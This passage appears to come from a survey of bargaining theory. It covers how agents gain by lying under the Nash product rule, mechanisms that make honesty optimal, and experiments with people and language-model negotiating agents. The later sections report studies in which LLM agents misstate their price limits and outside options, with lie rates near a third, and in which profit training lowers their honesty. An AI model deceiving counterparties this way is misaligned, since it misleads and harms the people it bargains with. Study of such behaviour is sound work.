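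Armstrong concludes that every bargaining solution is "maximally vulnerable to lying", but the harm depends on how large the set of admissible deals is. In the blocks example, where the roles take 2 and 6 units of work and the agents' worths are 3 and 6, every acceptable deal is admissible under the product rule, so agent 2 can declare 5 and take the whole surplus. Suppose the rule instead fixes the division in advance at 2.5 and 5.5 units, and the deal goes ahead if each agent's declared worth covers its share. Agent 2 can then bring about only that division or no deal, and an honest report gives it whichever is better for it.

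Armstrong's example of a rule immune to lying is a random dictator, where a lottery picks one agent to choose the outcome. Armstrong suspects that all such rules are variants of this one. The fixed division is an exception, because either agent can veto it, but the suspicion is nearly right when the agents have no veto. *When is Truthfully Allocating Chores no Harder than Goods?* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) studies two agents who must divide a set of divisible chores completely. If a rule treats the agents alike and responds smoothly to their reports, honesty is always optimal only if the rule offers both agents the same fixed menu of bundles, lets each agent choose as if that agent were dictator, and averages the two results.

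Such rules can waste a lot of work. Suppose agent 1 needs 100 hours for job A and 1 hour for job B, and agent 2 needs the reverse. The best division takes 2 hours in total, but splitting both jobs equally takes 101. Li and colleagues prove that under any smooth honest rule for two agents, the total can exceed the minimum by any factor. The result looks less severe if each agent would otherwise do both jobs alone. They would then work 202 hours in total, so the equal split would save 101 hours and the best division would save 200.

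Armstrong's proof also assumes that agent 1 is honest and that agent 2 knows agent 1's utilities. Armstrong suggests hiding one's utilities, or dealing with many partners at once so that no single lie works with all of them. But the agents in the blocks example understated their worths even when neither knew the other's.

### Lying about likes and dislikes

Limiting what agents can declare doesn't always help either. In *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (Aziz and Brown, 2020), agents report only whether they like each item (utility 1) or not (utility 0). The rule assigns one item to each agent by a lottery, chosen to maximise the product of the agents' gains over their baselines. Each agent's baseline is its utility from a completely random assignment.

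In one example, five agents share five items. Agents 1 and 2 like only item 1, agents 3 and 4 like only item 2, and agent 5 likes the other three. With honest reports, agent 2 gets item 1 with probability ½. If agent 2 claims to like item 2 as well, its baseline, the chance that a random item is one it claims to like, rises from 1/5 to 2/5. The rule gives each of the first four agents a gain of ¼ over its baseline, so agent 2 gets an item it claims to like with probability 13/20. This consists of an 11/20 chance of item 1 and a 1/10 chance of item 2. Since agent 2 actually likes only item 1, its true utility rises from ½ to 11/20.

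If the rule multiplies the utilities themselves, without subtracting a baseline, no agent can gain by lying about such preferences. An agent can gain by lying when the rule subtracts a baseline that depends on the agent's own report, as is often the case in joint plans too.

### Building honesty into the rule

Roger Myerson's *Incentive Compatibility and the Bargaining Problem* (1979) considers only rules under which honesty is an equilibrium, given what the agents believe about each other. This excludes less than it seems to, because whatever agents can achieve by lying under one rule, they can achieve honestly under another that alters their reports as they would have.

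In the earlier case where neither agent knew the other's worth, both understated their own, agent 1 by (w₁ − 2.5)/3. If the rule itself subtracts these amounts from the reported worths, neither agent gains by lying if the other reports honestly. Honest reports then lead to the same outcome as before, including the missed deals, so honesty alone doesn't save any surplus.

Myerson then chooses among the rules that make honest reports worthwhile, using a version of the Nash product that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had devised for private information. This version raises each agent's utility at each possible worth to the power of that worth's probability and multiplies the results.

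Suppose everyone knows that agent 1's worth is 3, but only agent 2 knows whether its own is 5.5 or 6.5, which are equally likely. Under the ordinary product rule, agent 2 would do 5.25 or 5.75 units, so with a worth of 6.5 it would save half a unit by declaring 5.5. Maximising the Harsanyi–Selten product over honest rules gives the following terms:

- If agent 2 declares 6.5, the deal goes ahead and agent 2 does 5.75 units.
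- If agent 2 declares 5.5, the deal goes ahead with probability ½ and agent 2 does 5 units.

With a worth of 6.5, agent 2 now gets 0.75 by being honest and ½ × 1.5 = 0.75 by lying, so it has no reason to lie. The cancelled deals lose an eighth of the expected surplus. A fixed division, with agent 2 always doing 5.25 units, would also remove the reason to lie, and would lose no surplus. But it has a lower Nash product because it leaves agent 1 with only 0.25, compared with an average of 0.375 under the rule that cancels deals.

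### Withholding part of the outcome

Myerson's honest rules depend on what the agents believe about each other. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, offer a rule for dividing goods under which honesty is optimal whatever the other agents report. They call it the Partial Allocation mechanism, and with equally weighted agents it has three steps:

1. Find the allocation with the largest product of declared utilities.
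2. For each agent, find the allocation that would have the largest product for the others if that agent were absent.
3. Let the agent keep only a fraction f of its share from step 1, and discard the rest. The fraction is the product of the other agents' utilities in step 1 divided by their product in step 2.

An agent therefore loses more if its presence costs the others more. To see why it should be honest, let x be the allocation from step 1. Agent 1's final utility is

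f₁ × u₁(x) = u₁(x) × (product of the others' utilities at x) / (their product without agent 1)

Agent 1's report can't affect the denominator. The numerator is the full Nash product, calculated with agent 1's true utility. Agent 1 therefore does best when the rule chooses the allocation that maximises this product, which it does if agent 1 reports honestly. The argument holds only if a fraction f of a bundle gives a fraction f of its utility.

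The guarantee of 1/e concerns how much an agent keeps. If one agent leaves, the proportional gains of the others add up to at most 1, because the original allocation had the largest product. With n agents, the others' product can therefore grow by a factor of at most

(1 + 1/(n − 1))ⁿ⁻¹

This factor is 2 for two agents and 9/4 for three, and it approaches e, about 2.718, as the group grows. Each agent therefore keeps at least half of the utility it would get under the product rule in a group of two, at least 4/9 in a group of three, and more than 1/e, or about 37%, in a group of any size. Cole and colleagues prove that no rule that makes honest reporting each agent's best choice can guarantee every agent more than (n + 1)/(2n) of that utility, where n is the number of agents. This limit is three-quarters for two agents and close to half for large groups.

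The loss is small when the agents want different things. *Truthfulness, Proportional Fairness, and Efficiency* (2012) describes the version for two agents, with utilities scaled so that getting everything is worth 1. Each agent keeps a fraction of its share equal to the other's utility under the product rule. If that rule gives both agents 0.9, they each end up with 0.81. If they value everything identically, each agent's utility falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

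### From goods to work

Cole and colleagues prove their results for goods, with a baseline of zero. The results also apply to work if each agent would otherwise do all the jobs alone and its hours for separate jobs can be added up, because the agents are then dividing relief from work, as in the previous section. The mechanism withholds some of that relief by keeping finished work from an agent, who then has to redo part of a job.

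In the earlier example, agent 1 needs three hours for job A and one for job B, while agent 2 needs one hour for each. The product rule relieves agent 1 of A and agent 2 of B. Relief from both jobs would save agent 1 four hours and agent 2 two, so their utilities, as fractions of those totals, are ¾ and ½. Agent 1 therefore keeps only half of its relief from A, and agent 2 only three-quarters of its relief from B. Agent 1 works 2.5 hours and saves 1.5, while agent 2 works 1.25 hours and saves 0.75.

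That result is poor, because both agents saved more in every misreporting equilibrium in the previous section. They would also save more by splitting each job equally, which requires no reports and saves one agent 2 hours and the other 1 hour. With two agents, the mechanism gives both the same fraction of complete relief, equal to the product of their scaled utilities. It beats an equal split only if that product is above ½, and here it is ⅜.

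The mechanism doesn't work for chores that somebody has to do exactly once and have no baseline. Li and colleagues can turn a rule that makes honest reports worthwhile when two agents divide goods into one that does the same for chores by swapping the agents' bundles, but only if the original rule allocates all the goods.

*A Truthful Cardinal Mechanism for One-Sided Matching* (Abebe, Cole and colleagues, 2019) extends Partial Allocation to goods with a non-zero baseline. As in Aziz and Brown's example, each agent must get one item, and the baseline is a random assignment. The mechanism picks half of the agents at random and applies Partial Allocation to their gains over the baseline. It gives each of these agents half of their resulting allocation and fills the rest of their share with random items. Then it repeats the process for the remaining agents. Honesty is optimal even though each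 baseline depends on the agent's own values, because agents receive the random items themselves, not a payment based on their reports. With fewer than four agents, the mechanism assigns all items at random, so two agents would gain nothing over the baseline.

### Cancelling deals

When each agent's worth for a joint plan is private, a rule can withhold part of both agents' gains by sometimes cancelling the deal. Suppose the agents have equal abilities and a lottery can split the surplus equally. Let L be a published figure at least as large as any possible surplus. If the declared surplus is R, the deal goes ahead with probability R/L.

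Let S be the surplus when agent 1 is honest, given what agent 2 has declared. If agent 1 understates its worth by δ, its utility from a completed deal rises to (S + δ)/2, but the deal goes ahead with probability (S − δ)/L. Its expected utility is

(S + δ)/2 × (S − δ)/L = (S² − δ²)/2L

This is largest at δ = 0, so honesty is optimal whatever agent 2 declares. The designers could get the same average result by drawing a division at random from a range of length L and adopting it if both declared worths cover it. In this case, at least, the idea behind Partial Allocation works for burdens with a non-zero baseline.

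The table compares three rules for the blocks example when agent 1's worth is uniformly distributed between 2 and 4 and agent 2's between 4 and 6. The random division gives agent 1 between 2 and 4 units.

| Rule | Always optimal to be honest? | Share of worthwhile deals completed | Share of possible surplus obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule, both agents understating | No | 9/16 | 84% |
| Fixed division of 3 and 5 units | Yes | 1/2 | 75% |
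| Random division | Yes | 1/3 | 50% |

Both honest rules waste more than the lies they prevent would. Their advantage is that an agent needn't know or guess anything about its opponent. They also need a firm commitment from the designers, because both agents may want to reopen the talks after a cancelled deal. The strict mechanism, which ends the talks when both declarations are too low, needs the same commitment.

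### Side payments

The share that Partial Allocation discards works like a payment. Cole and colleagues show that replacing utilities with their logarithms turns the discarded fraction into the payment used in a well-known family of mechanisms that encourage honest reports. One of these is the Clarke tax, under which an agent whose report changes the group's decision pays for the loss this causes the others.

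The tax applies to the blocks example, with worths of 3 and 6, if the agents have a common currency. Suppose each agent would do 4 units, and the plan goes ahead if the declared gains add up to at least zero. Agent 1 would lose 1 and agent 2 would gain 2, so the plan goes ahead. It wouldn't have done so without agent 2's report, so agent 2 pays a tax of 1. Agent 2 can't reduce that tax by declaring a different worth unless doing so stops the plan. Agent 1 could stop the plan by declaring a worth below 2, but it would then owe a tax of 2 for the gain that agent 2 lost.

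Both agents are therefore honest, and the plan goes ahead because it is worth more than it costs. But agent 1 ends up with −1 and agent 2 with 1, so the tax takes the whole surplus and agent 1 would have preferred no talks. Giving the tax to agent 1 would solve both problems if the reports stayed honest, but agent 1 would then understate its worth to increase its compensation.

Another scheme makes both agents willing to take part. Each does whatever work the other's declared worth doesn't cover, so agent 1 does 8 − 6 = 2 units and agent 2 does 8 − 3 = 5. Neither can reduce its own work by lying, and both get a utility of 1. However, together they do only 7 of the 8 units the plan needs, so an outsider has to do the remaining unit. This shortfall always equals the surplus.

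These calculations apply to burdens as well as goods, and to nonzero baselines. The difficulty is finding someone to collect the tax or do the missing work. Without money, agents could do pointless work as the tax, but that effort would be wasted, whereas a monetary tax would go to someone outside the group.

### Limiting the gain from lying

A designer can also keep the product rule and accept that agents will lie, provided they can't gain much by it. The incentive ratio of a rule is the largest factor by which lying can multiply an agent's utility. A ratio of 1 means that no agent can gain by lying.

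Previous work had shown that no rule for dividing a budget among projects can be efficient, make honesty optimal and give every voter at least some utility. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026) proves that the product rule has an incentive ratio of exactly 2 for this problem. The ratio holds for any concave utilities that are never negative.

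Their proof compares the honest outcome with the outcome after one voter lies. It divides each of the n voters' utility after the lie by their utility before it. These ratios add up to at most n, because the honest outcome has the largest product of utilities. Aziz and colleagues also show that a single voter, honest or not, can't reduce the product of the other voters' utilities by more than a factor of e. The ratios of the other n − 1 voters therefore add up to more than n − 2, so the liar's ratio is less than 2.

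Other rules do worse. Under the egalitarian rule, the possible gain grows in proportion to the number of projects. Aziz and colleagues also prove that no rule that meets a fairness condition called average fair share can have a ratio below 2. The condition requires that when all the voters in a group approve of the same project, their average utility is at least the group's share of the electorate. In their simulations, some voter could gain by lying under the product rule in almost every case, but the gain was always small.

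A designer can lower the incentive ratio by giving up some of the benefits of the product rule. *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (2023) shows that for large groups, a rule's guaranteed share of the product-rule benchmark can't be much more than half its incentive ratio. A ratio of 1.4 therefore limits the guarantee to about 70%. A ratio of 1, which means no one can gain by lying, limits it to about 50%, the same bound Cole and colleagues found for honest rules.

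The factor of 2 doesn't hold for larger groups when an agent can misreport its baseline. By understating its baseline, one of n agents can raise its utility from S/n to nearly S, a factor of nearly 2 for a pair and nearly 10 for a group of ten. The theorem by Aziz and colleagues doesn't cover this case because a low baseline gives some deals a negative utility, which lets the liar threaten to veto them. A voter in the budget problem has no veto. *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (2016) extends the measure to traders who start with their own goods, which is closer to a non-zero baseline but still concerns goods.

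### Tasks that agents can't divide

Most of these rules divide tasks into fractions or draw lots for them. Honest reporting is harder to achieve if each task must go to one agent and the rule can't use chance. A common test of fairness compares an agent's burden with its maximin share, which is the burden of the worse bundle when the agent splits the tasks into two bundles as evenly as it can. Li and colleagues show that with ten tasks and two agents, no rule of this kind can both make honesty worthwhile and guarantee that each agent's burden is less than 1.8 times its maximin share. *Truthful-in-Expectation MMS Allocations for Chores* (2026) notes that the factor approaches 2 as the number of tasks grows. A factor of 2 is hardly a guarantee, since even an agent that did every task would bear at most twice its maximin share.

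Lotteries can help make honesty worthwhile, especially if the agents can make only simple reports. Li and colleagues construct a lottery rule for cases where each agent finds each task either hard or easy, and the two cost levels are the same for everyone. Under this rule, honesty minimises an agent's expected cost, and the lottery is efficient and free of envy on average. After the draw, an agent may envy another, but not if it could drop one of its own tasks. The rule works for any number of agents and wastes nothing. It applies to burdens, but because it has no baseline, it doesn't guarantee that agents do better than they would alone.

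### Checking the work

Armstrong's proof doesn't apply when a rule can use evidence as well as declarations. In *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents*, Clinton, Chen and colleagues (2025) study agents that each want to estimate the same unknown averages. They can collect samples themselves or share them. An agent's penalty is its estimation error plus the cost of the samples it collects, and its baseline is its penalty from working alone.

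In one example, three agents estimate a single average. A sample costs them 0.033, 0.066 and 0.1, respectively.

| Division | Samples collected by agents 1, 2 and 3 | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 55, 39 and 32 | 3.6, 5.1 and 6.3 |
| Lowest total penalty | 95, 0 and 0 | 4.2, 1.1 and 1.1 |
| Lowest total with nobody worse off than alone | 71, 7 and 0 | 3.6, 1.7 and 1.3 |
| Largest product of savings | 35, 23 and 16 | 2.5, 2.9 and 2.9 |
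| Equal penalties | 41, 21 and 14 | 2.7 each |

The product rule spreads the work more evenly than the rules that minimise the total penalty, but agents still have a reason to collect less than they agreed. Counting the samples each agent submits doesn't prevent this, because an agent can submit invented numbers, wait for the group's average and then subtract its inventions from it. That agent gets a good estimate without collecting any samples, while the other agents get a corrupted one.

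The mechanism therefore compares each agent's submission with a sample of the other agents' data. The further apart the two averages are, the more random noise it adds to the rest of the data before calculating that agent's estimate. An agent that invents numbers can expect a poor estimate. Honest agents also get some noise, because samples differ by chance. Before making these comparisons, the mechanism adjusts the agreed division so that, where possible, the other agents provide enough data to check each submission.

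Clinton and colleagues prove that when the others collect and report their data as agreed, each agent does best to do the same. No agent then does worse than it would alone. If sharing the data for each average separately would also leave no agent worse off, each agent's penalty is at most eight times its penalty under the bargained division. The result applies to burdens with a non-zero baseline and covers divisions chosen by the product rule. But a factor of eight is a weak guarantee for small groups. In the example, the limit allows agent 1 a penalty of 20, although its penalty is only 3.6 if it works alone. If all the agents have the same costs, the limit falls below the penalty for working alone only when there are more than 64 agents.

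The paper also shows why it requires honest behaviour to be optimal only when the others are honest. If honest behaviour is optimal whatever the others do, each agent's penalty is at least half what that agent would face alone, however large the group.

The mechanism can check the data because the agents all sample the same thing. It assumes that everyone knows each agent's cost per sample, so it doesn't protect against an agent that exaggerates its costs to get a lighter share. A private worth is even harder to check, because the work an agent does leaves no evidence of how much more it would have done.

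The choice of rule can make it easier to detect lies about how burdensome tasks are. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016) examines the competitive rule, which divides tasks using market prices. Under this rule, a small lie about a task the agent doesn't end up doing has no effect on the division. Agents can still gain by lying about the tasks they do, but others can more easily check those claims by watching the work. An agent who greatly exaggerates a task's burden may avoid the task altogether, in which case others can't check the claim this way.

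## Do people and language-model agents bargain as the formula predicts?

Under the product rule, a risk-neutral bargainer who would get a dollar more if talks failed should get 50 cents more from an agreement. Anbarci and Feltovich tested this with people who bargained over a sum of money against changing opponents. Both sides knew the size of the sum and what each would get if they failed to agree, and these payoffs varied from one round to the next. Some subjects played a demand game, in which both name an amount at the same time and get it only if the two amounts total no more than the sum. Others could exchange offers freely.

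In both games, subjects responded to their own and their opponent's disagreement payoffs only about half as much as the formula predicts. An extra dollar in a subject's own disagreement payoff brought them roughly 25 cents more in the agreement. Quadrupling the sum didn't remove this underreaction.

Anbarci and Feltovich show that concern for the other person can account for this. A simple form of this concern is a dislike of inequality. Suppose two people divide $10, and each dollar of difference between their payoffs bothers each of them as much as losing 25 cents. Person 2 gets nothing if the talks fail.

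| Person 1's disagreement payoff | Person 1's share if both are selfish | Person 1's share if both dislike inequality |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $5 | $5 |
| $2 | $6 | $5 |
| $4 | $7 | $5 |
| $6 | $8 | $6.67 |

The product rule produces both columns. In the last column, person 1 gains $1.67 over the whole range instead of $3, and small changes in the disagreement payoff have no effect.

If people divided work this way, an agent that understated its baseline by one unit would avoid about a quarter of a unit of work. The gain might be even smaller, because the subjects knew the disagreement payoffs were real, but a bargaining partner can doubt the agent's claim.

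### Equal chips or equal money

Under the product rule, tripling the value of all of one side's gains doesn't change the division. People don't bargain that way when they can see that the gains are worth more to one side. In a 1975 experiment by Nydegger and Owen, ten pairs of students sat face to face and divided 60 poker chips, worth 1 cent each to one student and 2 cents each to the other. The product rule predicts 30 chips each. All ten pairs agreed to give 40 chips to the student who got 1 cent per chip and 20 to the other, so both students received 40 cents.

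In the labelling job, firms that behaved like these students would divide the work so that each saved the same number of hours, even though this takes more total work than the product rule's division.

Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, separated the effect of the payoffs from the effect of knowing about them. Their 92 players bargained anonymously through computer terminals, each playing four games against different opponents. In some games, the two players could divide 100 chips as they liked. In others, each chip that player 2 gave up freed two for player 1. Chips were worth 1 cent to player 1 and either 1 or 3 cents to player 2. Some players knew what both players' chips were worth, and others knew only the value of their own. A monitor intercepted any message that would have revealed the values, so these players could neither disclose them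 nor lie about them.

The players reached agreement in 177 of 184 games, and 164 of those agreements wasted no chips. The table shows how many more chips player 1 received than player 2, on average, in the games with no other restriction.

| Value of a chip to players 1 and 2 | Who knew both values | One-for-one games | Two-for-one games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent and 1 cent | Both players | 0.0 | 2.1 |
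| 1 cent and 1 cent | Neither player | 2.0 | 7.3 |
| 1 cent and 3 cents | Both players | 35.4 | 44.8 |
| 1 cent and 3 cents | Neither player | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| Product rule, any values | | 0 | 37.5 |

When the chips had different values and both players knew it, the agreements moved most of the way from an equal split of the chips to an equal split of the money, which would require differences of 50 and 60 chips. The average difference of 44.8 is fairly close to the 37.5 that the product rule predicts, but only by coincidence, since seven of the twelve pairs in that game agreed on exactly 90 chips and 30, which gave each player 90 cents.

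The rule also predicted poorly when players didn't know each other's values. In the two-for-one games, it predicts 75 chips for player 1 and 37.5 for player 2, but these pairs mostly settled near 50 each. Players moved towards equal money when they could compare money and divided the chips equally when they could compare only chips, so they seem to have equalised whatever both of them could see.

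Under the product rule, player 2 gains nothing by claiming that a 3-cent chip is worth only 1 cent, because the claim only changes the scale of player 2's utility. Against the players in this experiment, the same lie could have increased player 2's earnings. When both players knew the values in the one-for-one game, player 2 got about 32 chips, worth 97 cents. If player 1 had believed that the chips were worth 1 cent to both, player 2 could have expected 50 chips, worth $1.50.

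The results fit Nash's other conditions better. Limiting player 2 to 60 chips in some games made no significant difference, as independence of irrelevant alternatives requires. With that limit, Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule would have given player 1 a lead of 25 chips in the one-for-one game. When both players' chips were worth 1 cent, the average lead was below 2 chips.

Most pairs also would not waste chances of winning for the sake of equality. In a further game, Roth and Malouf let pairs divide chances of winning a $10 prize instead of $5, with at most 60% for player 1 and 30% for player 2. Equalising the chances would have meant throwing away half of player 1's. Seventeen of 19 pairs took the full 60% and 30%, the division the product rule also selects.

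### Translating prices into work

Language-model agents already bargain for people. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a week-long trial in December 2025 in which the AI company Anthropic let its Claude agents trade belongings on behalf of about seventy employees. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total.

That trial was about prices, as are most of the experiments with self-interested agents. The results carry over to some joint plans, because the arithmetic can be identical. A buyer who values an item at v and a seller whose cost is c gain v − p and p − c from a sale at price p. Now let agent 1 do p units of a joint plan that takes T units in total, while agent 2 does the rest. Their gains are

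agent 1: w₁ − p

agent 2: w₂ − (T − p) = p − (T − w₂)

Agent 1 therefore corresponds to a buyer with value v = w₁, and agent 2 to a seller with cost c = T − w₂. In the blocks example, where the worths are 3 and 6 and the plan takes 8 units, the buyer's value is 3 and the seller's cost is 2, so the product rule gives a price of 2.5. Overstating the seller's cost by half a unit is equivalent to understating agent 2's worth by half a unit.

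Experiments on prices can show how agents split a surplus and whether they misstate their limits. They don't test whether agents would hide tasks, accept a lottery over roles, or give each task to whoever does it best. Applying the results to the division of work also assumes that the agents are equally able and can divide the work as finely as they like.

### Do language models split the surplus evenly?

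When both sides know each other's limits, some models divide the surplus almost as the product rule predicts. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B each bargain against a copy of itself over ten cheap goods, such as rice and soap. Both sides named a price at the same time in each of up to six rounds, and they traded at the midpoint if the buyer's price was at least the seller's. With full information, the models reached a deal in at least 98.8% of trials, and buyers took between 50% and 56% of the surplus.

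A different protocol can give very different results. Erdogan and colleagues tested ten other models, also against copies of themselves, but had the two sides take turns. They scored each deal by its Nash product, scaled so that an even split scores 1 and no deal scores 0. A score of 0.83 corresponds to a split of about 71 to 29, and 0.17 to about 96 to 4.

Agents knew either the exact cost and value or only whether a profitable price existed. With the exact figures and a limit of six messages, agreements scored an average of 0.92 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.83 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.17 for Grok 4.7. With less information, Grok 4.7's agreements scored 0.89, but it reached agreement only 80% of the time, compared with 100% when it knew the figures. GPT-5.1 showed a similar pattern with four messages. When it knew the figures, its agreement rate rose from 70% to 93.3%, while the score of its agreements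 fell from 0.84 to 0.24.

The extreme splits may be rational. The last message could only accept or reject, so the agent that spoke first always had the last chance to make an offer. A purely selfish opponent should accept almost anything at that point rather than leave with nothing, so a first speaker who reasons backward from there can expect nearly the whole surplus. Grok 4.7 sellers got 98.7% when they spoke first and 17.4% when they spoke second, which is closer to that equilibrium than an even split would be. Nash's conditions don't account for the order of moves, so a designer who wants an even split can't rely on the models to produce one under every protocol.

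Exact information had no consistent effect. With six messages, it raised the overall score for seven of the ten models and lowered it for three. Roth and Malouf's players agreed on divisions closer to equal money when they knew the other side's payoffs.

### A supply contract with private information

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) examined a harder problem, in which a buyer and seller agree on a quantity and a payment. The seller's cost is 30 per unit and the buyer can resell each unit for 60, but only the buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40. The agents take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and each round of delay shrinks their payoffs. The benchmark is a Bayesian equilibrium, in which both sides choose optimally given what they can infer from each other's offers.

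The whole programme ran to 9,840 negotiations. In the main block of 2,160, each of nine models bargained with a copy of itself.

| Models | Agreements | Surplus realised | Average rounds | Irrational contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max | 100.0% | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-32B | 99.9% | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 96.8% | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |
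| Bayesian benchmark | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.25 | none |

Overall, the agents agreed 98.9% of the time and realised 95.4% of the surplus before discounting for delay. After discounting for the extra rounds, they kept only 66.2%, compared with 96.4% in the benchmark.

A contract counts as irrational if one side accepts an expected loss, which the instructions forbade. GPT-4o-mini accepted such a loss in 36.2% of negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%. Both are early models, and they are the only ones in the study that don't reason before answering. In 109 of the 138 irrational contracts, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. Buyers have the harder calculation because they must average over uncertain demand, while sellers only have to cover their costs. The equivalent in a joint plan is an agent that accepts more work than its goal is worth. Newer models still occasionally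 make this mistake. In Erdogan and colleagues' price experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a losing offer in 8.9% of negotiations when it had no information about the other side, but never when it had the exact figures.

As in Rubinstein's model, the more patient side got more of the surplus, but patience had less effect than the benchmark predicts. When the seller was much more patient, the models gave the buyer 40.2% of the surplus, compared with about 13% in the benchmark. When the buyer was much more patient, they gave it 70.9%, compared with about 91%. The buyer's share therefore rose by 31 points, about two-fifths of the predicted 78. Anbarci and Feltovich's subjects showed a similarly weak response, although to disagreement payoffs rather than patience. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations,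 in which more patient buyers also got lower prices.

Liang and Xu point out that an owner can choose how patient its agent acts, regardless of how much delay hurts the owner. This amounts to a misreport written into the agent's instructions. The experimental design explained only about 15% of the total variation in buyers' shares, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation. An owner therefore couldn't predict any single deal very well from the agent's patience.

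The division also varied with the company that made the model. In the same games and with the same payoffs, buyers averaged 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. A formula that uses only payoffs and patience can't predict these differences. When leading models from different companies bargained with each other, Gemini-3-Pro took 66.7% as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller, while Qwen3-Max took 27.3% as a seller.

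### Misstated limits

In theory, an agent that knows its opponent's limit can misstate its own and take nearly the whole surplus. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested this by telling one side its opponent's limit and telling the other side only the range in which its opponent's limit lay.

The informed agents did try to mislead. GPT-5.2, itself one of the five models, read the transcripts and rated the informed agents' honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against their own interest). The five models' averages were between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. Some claims were false. In one trial, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller stated a minimum price about $1 above its real one. The uninformed agents averaged between 2.25 and 2.7 on a similar scale of credulity, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them.

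Yet the uninformed side took more of the surplus, 58% to 70% when it was the buyer and 62% to 68% when it was the seller. The offers help explain why. In about two-thirds of trials, the uninformed agent opened with a price beyond the other side's true limit, which agents with full information rarely did. The informed agent then conceded more than it would have if both had known everything. Tough openings were fairly safe in this set-up because buyers' possible values were always above sellers', so a profitable price always existed.

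*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between knowledge and results when agents bargained over several issues. Agents told about the other side's preferences represented them accurately and early in their reasoning, but didn't reliably get better deals. The final terms depended more on the opening offers than on how much each side valued the issues. The earlier calculations, in which agent 2 knows agent 1's worth and declares exactly 5, therefore assume a skill these models lacked.

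Training can make a language model bargain harder. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B to maximise its own profit. Training the buyer lowered the price by about 45% of the surplus, and training the seller raised it by 35% to 47%. The trained side's honesty rating fell in both cases, although the training did not reward deception. One trained seller got an average price above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average. When the same model learned both roles by playing against itself, it closed fewer deals and lost up to 14% of the available surplus in some conditions. Two agents that both understate their worths also risk missing deals and losing surplus.

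In the supply-chain experiment, a buyer could gain by acting as though demand were low, much as an agent can gain by understating its worth. Liang and Xu found signs of such imitation in an average of 13.8% of turns by high-demand buyers and 1.3% of turns by low-demand buyers. But buyers imitated least when they were impatient, when in theory they should do it most.

Agents can also lie about their private outside options. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used business-school exercises in which agents negotiate prices or job terms and know only their own alternatives. Judging by the transcripts, the lie rate was about 40% for Gemini-3-Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while rates for xAI models ranged from single digits to the low teens. These rates don't correspond to how well pairs cooperate. In a job-offer exercise, pairs of GPT-5 agents realised 96.0% of the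 largest possible joint gain, compared with 87.4% for 23 pairs of business students and 80.0% for pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents.

There is much less evidence on whether the other side notices a lie. The credulity ratings measure how far an agent accepted claims, not how often it identified false ones. Erdogan and colleagues describe two successful challenges in their experiment on trading resources. In one, GPT-5.1 called a counteroffer "more balanced" although it raised GPT-5.1's own share from 26.7% to 93.3%, and the other agent objected and got better terms. In the other, a Gemini agent disputed GPT-5.1's claim that no worthwhile trade existed and secured the best possible trade. In both cases, the agent that objected could see enough to check the claim, but an agent usually can't check a claim about what something is privately worth to the other side.

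### Dividing tasks instead of money

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) comes closest to studying the division of a joint plan. It proposes software that checks whether agents' messages follow the rules of a negotiation procedure, and it tests two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout 17B, on three problems.

The first concerned two divisible goods. One agent valued good A twice as much as good B, and the other had the opposite preference. The product rule gives each agent all of its favourite, which produces the highest possible total, while an even split of both goods produces 75% of it. In free conversation, the models agreed in at least 90% of 30 trials, and those agreements averaged 75% to 76% of the highest total, about the same as an even split. With a fixed message format, both always agreed, and the averages were between 76% and 84%. Like Roth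 and Malouf's players, the models seem to have favoured equal quantities. In a joint plan, this would mean splitting every task in half instead of giving each agent the tasks it finds easier.

The second problem was a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so honest bidding is optimal. The item was worth 90 to one bidder and at most 65 to the others. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials (an honesty rate of 100%), but Llama 3.1 did so in only one (3.3%). Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a procedure that makes honesty optimal doesn't ensure honest behaviour. However, the 3.3% figure exaggerates the problem, because Llama 3.1's bids ranged from 75 to 100 and averaged only about 1 below the true value. All of them won and none could have changed the price, so they look more like imprecision than an attempt to gain by lying.

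The third problem was a real division of work. Three agents with private costs had to assign five indivisible tasks within six rounds, and all three had to accept exactly the same assignment. They succeeded in 1 of 24 trials, with an assignment that achieved 52.2% efficiency. The result is little evidence of how the agents would bargain, because the models were all small and needed unanimous agreement, so they may have been unable to coordinate in time. Albayaydh and Zhao meant to test free conversation, but their prompts demanded a strict message format, and they kept no transcripts that could show what went wrong.

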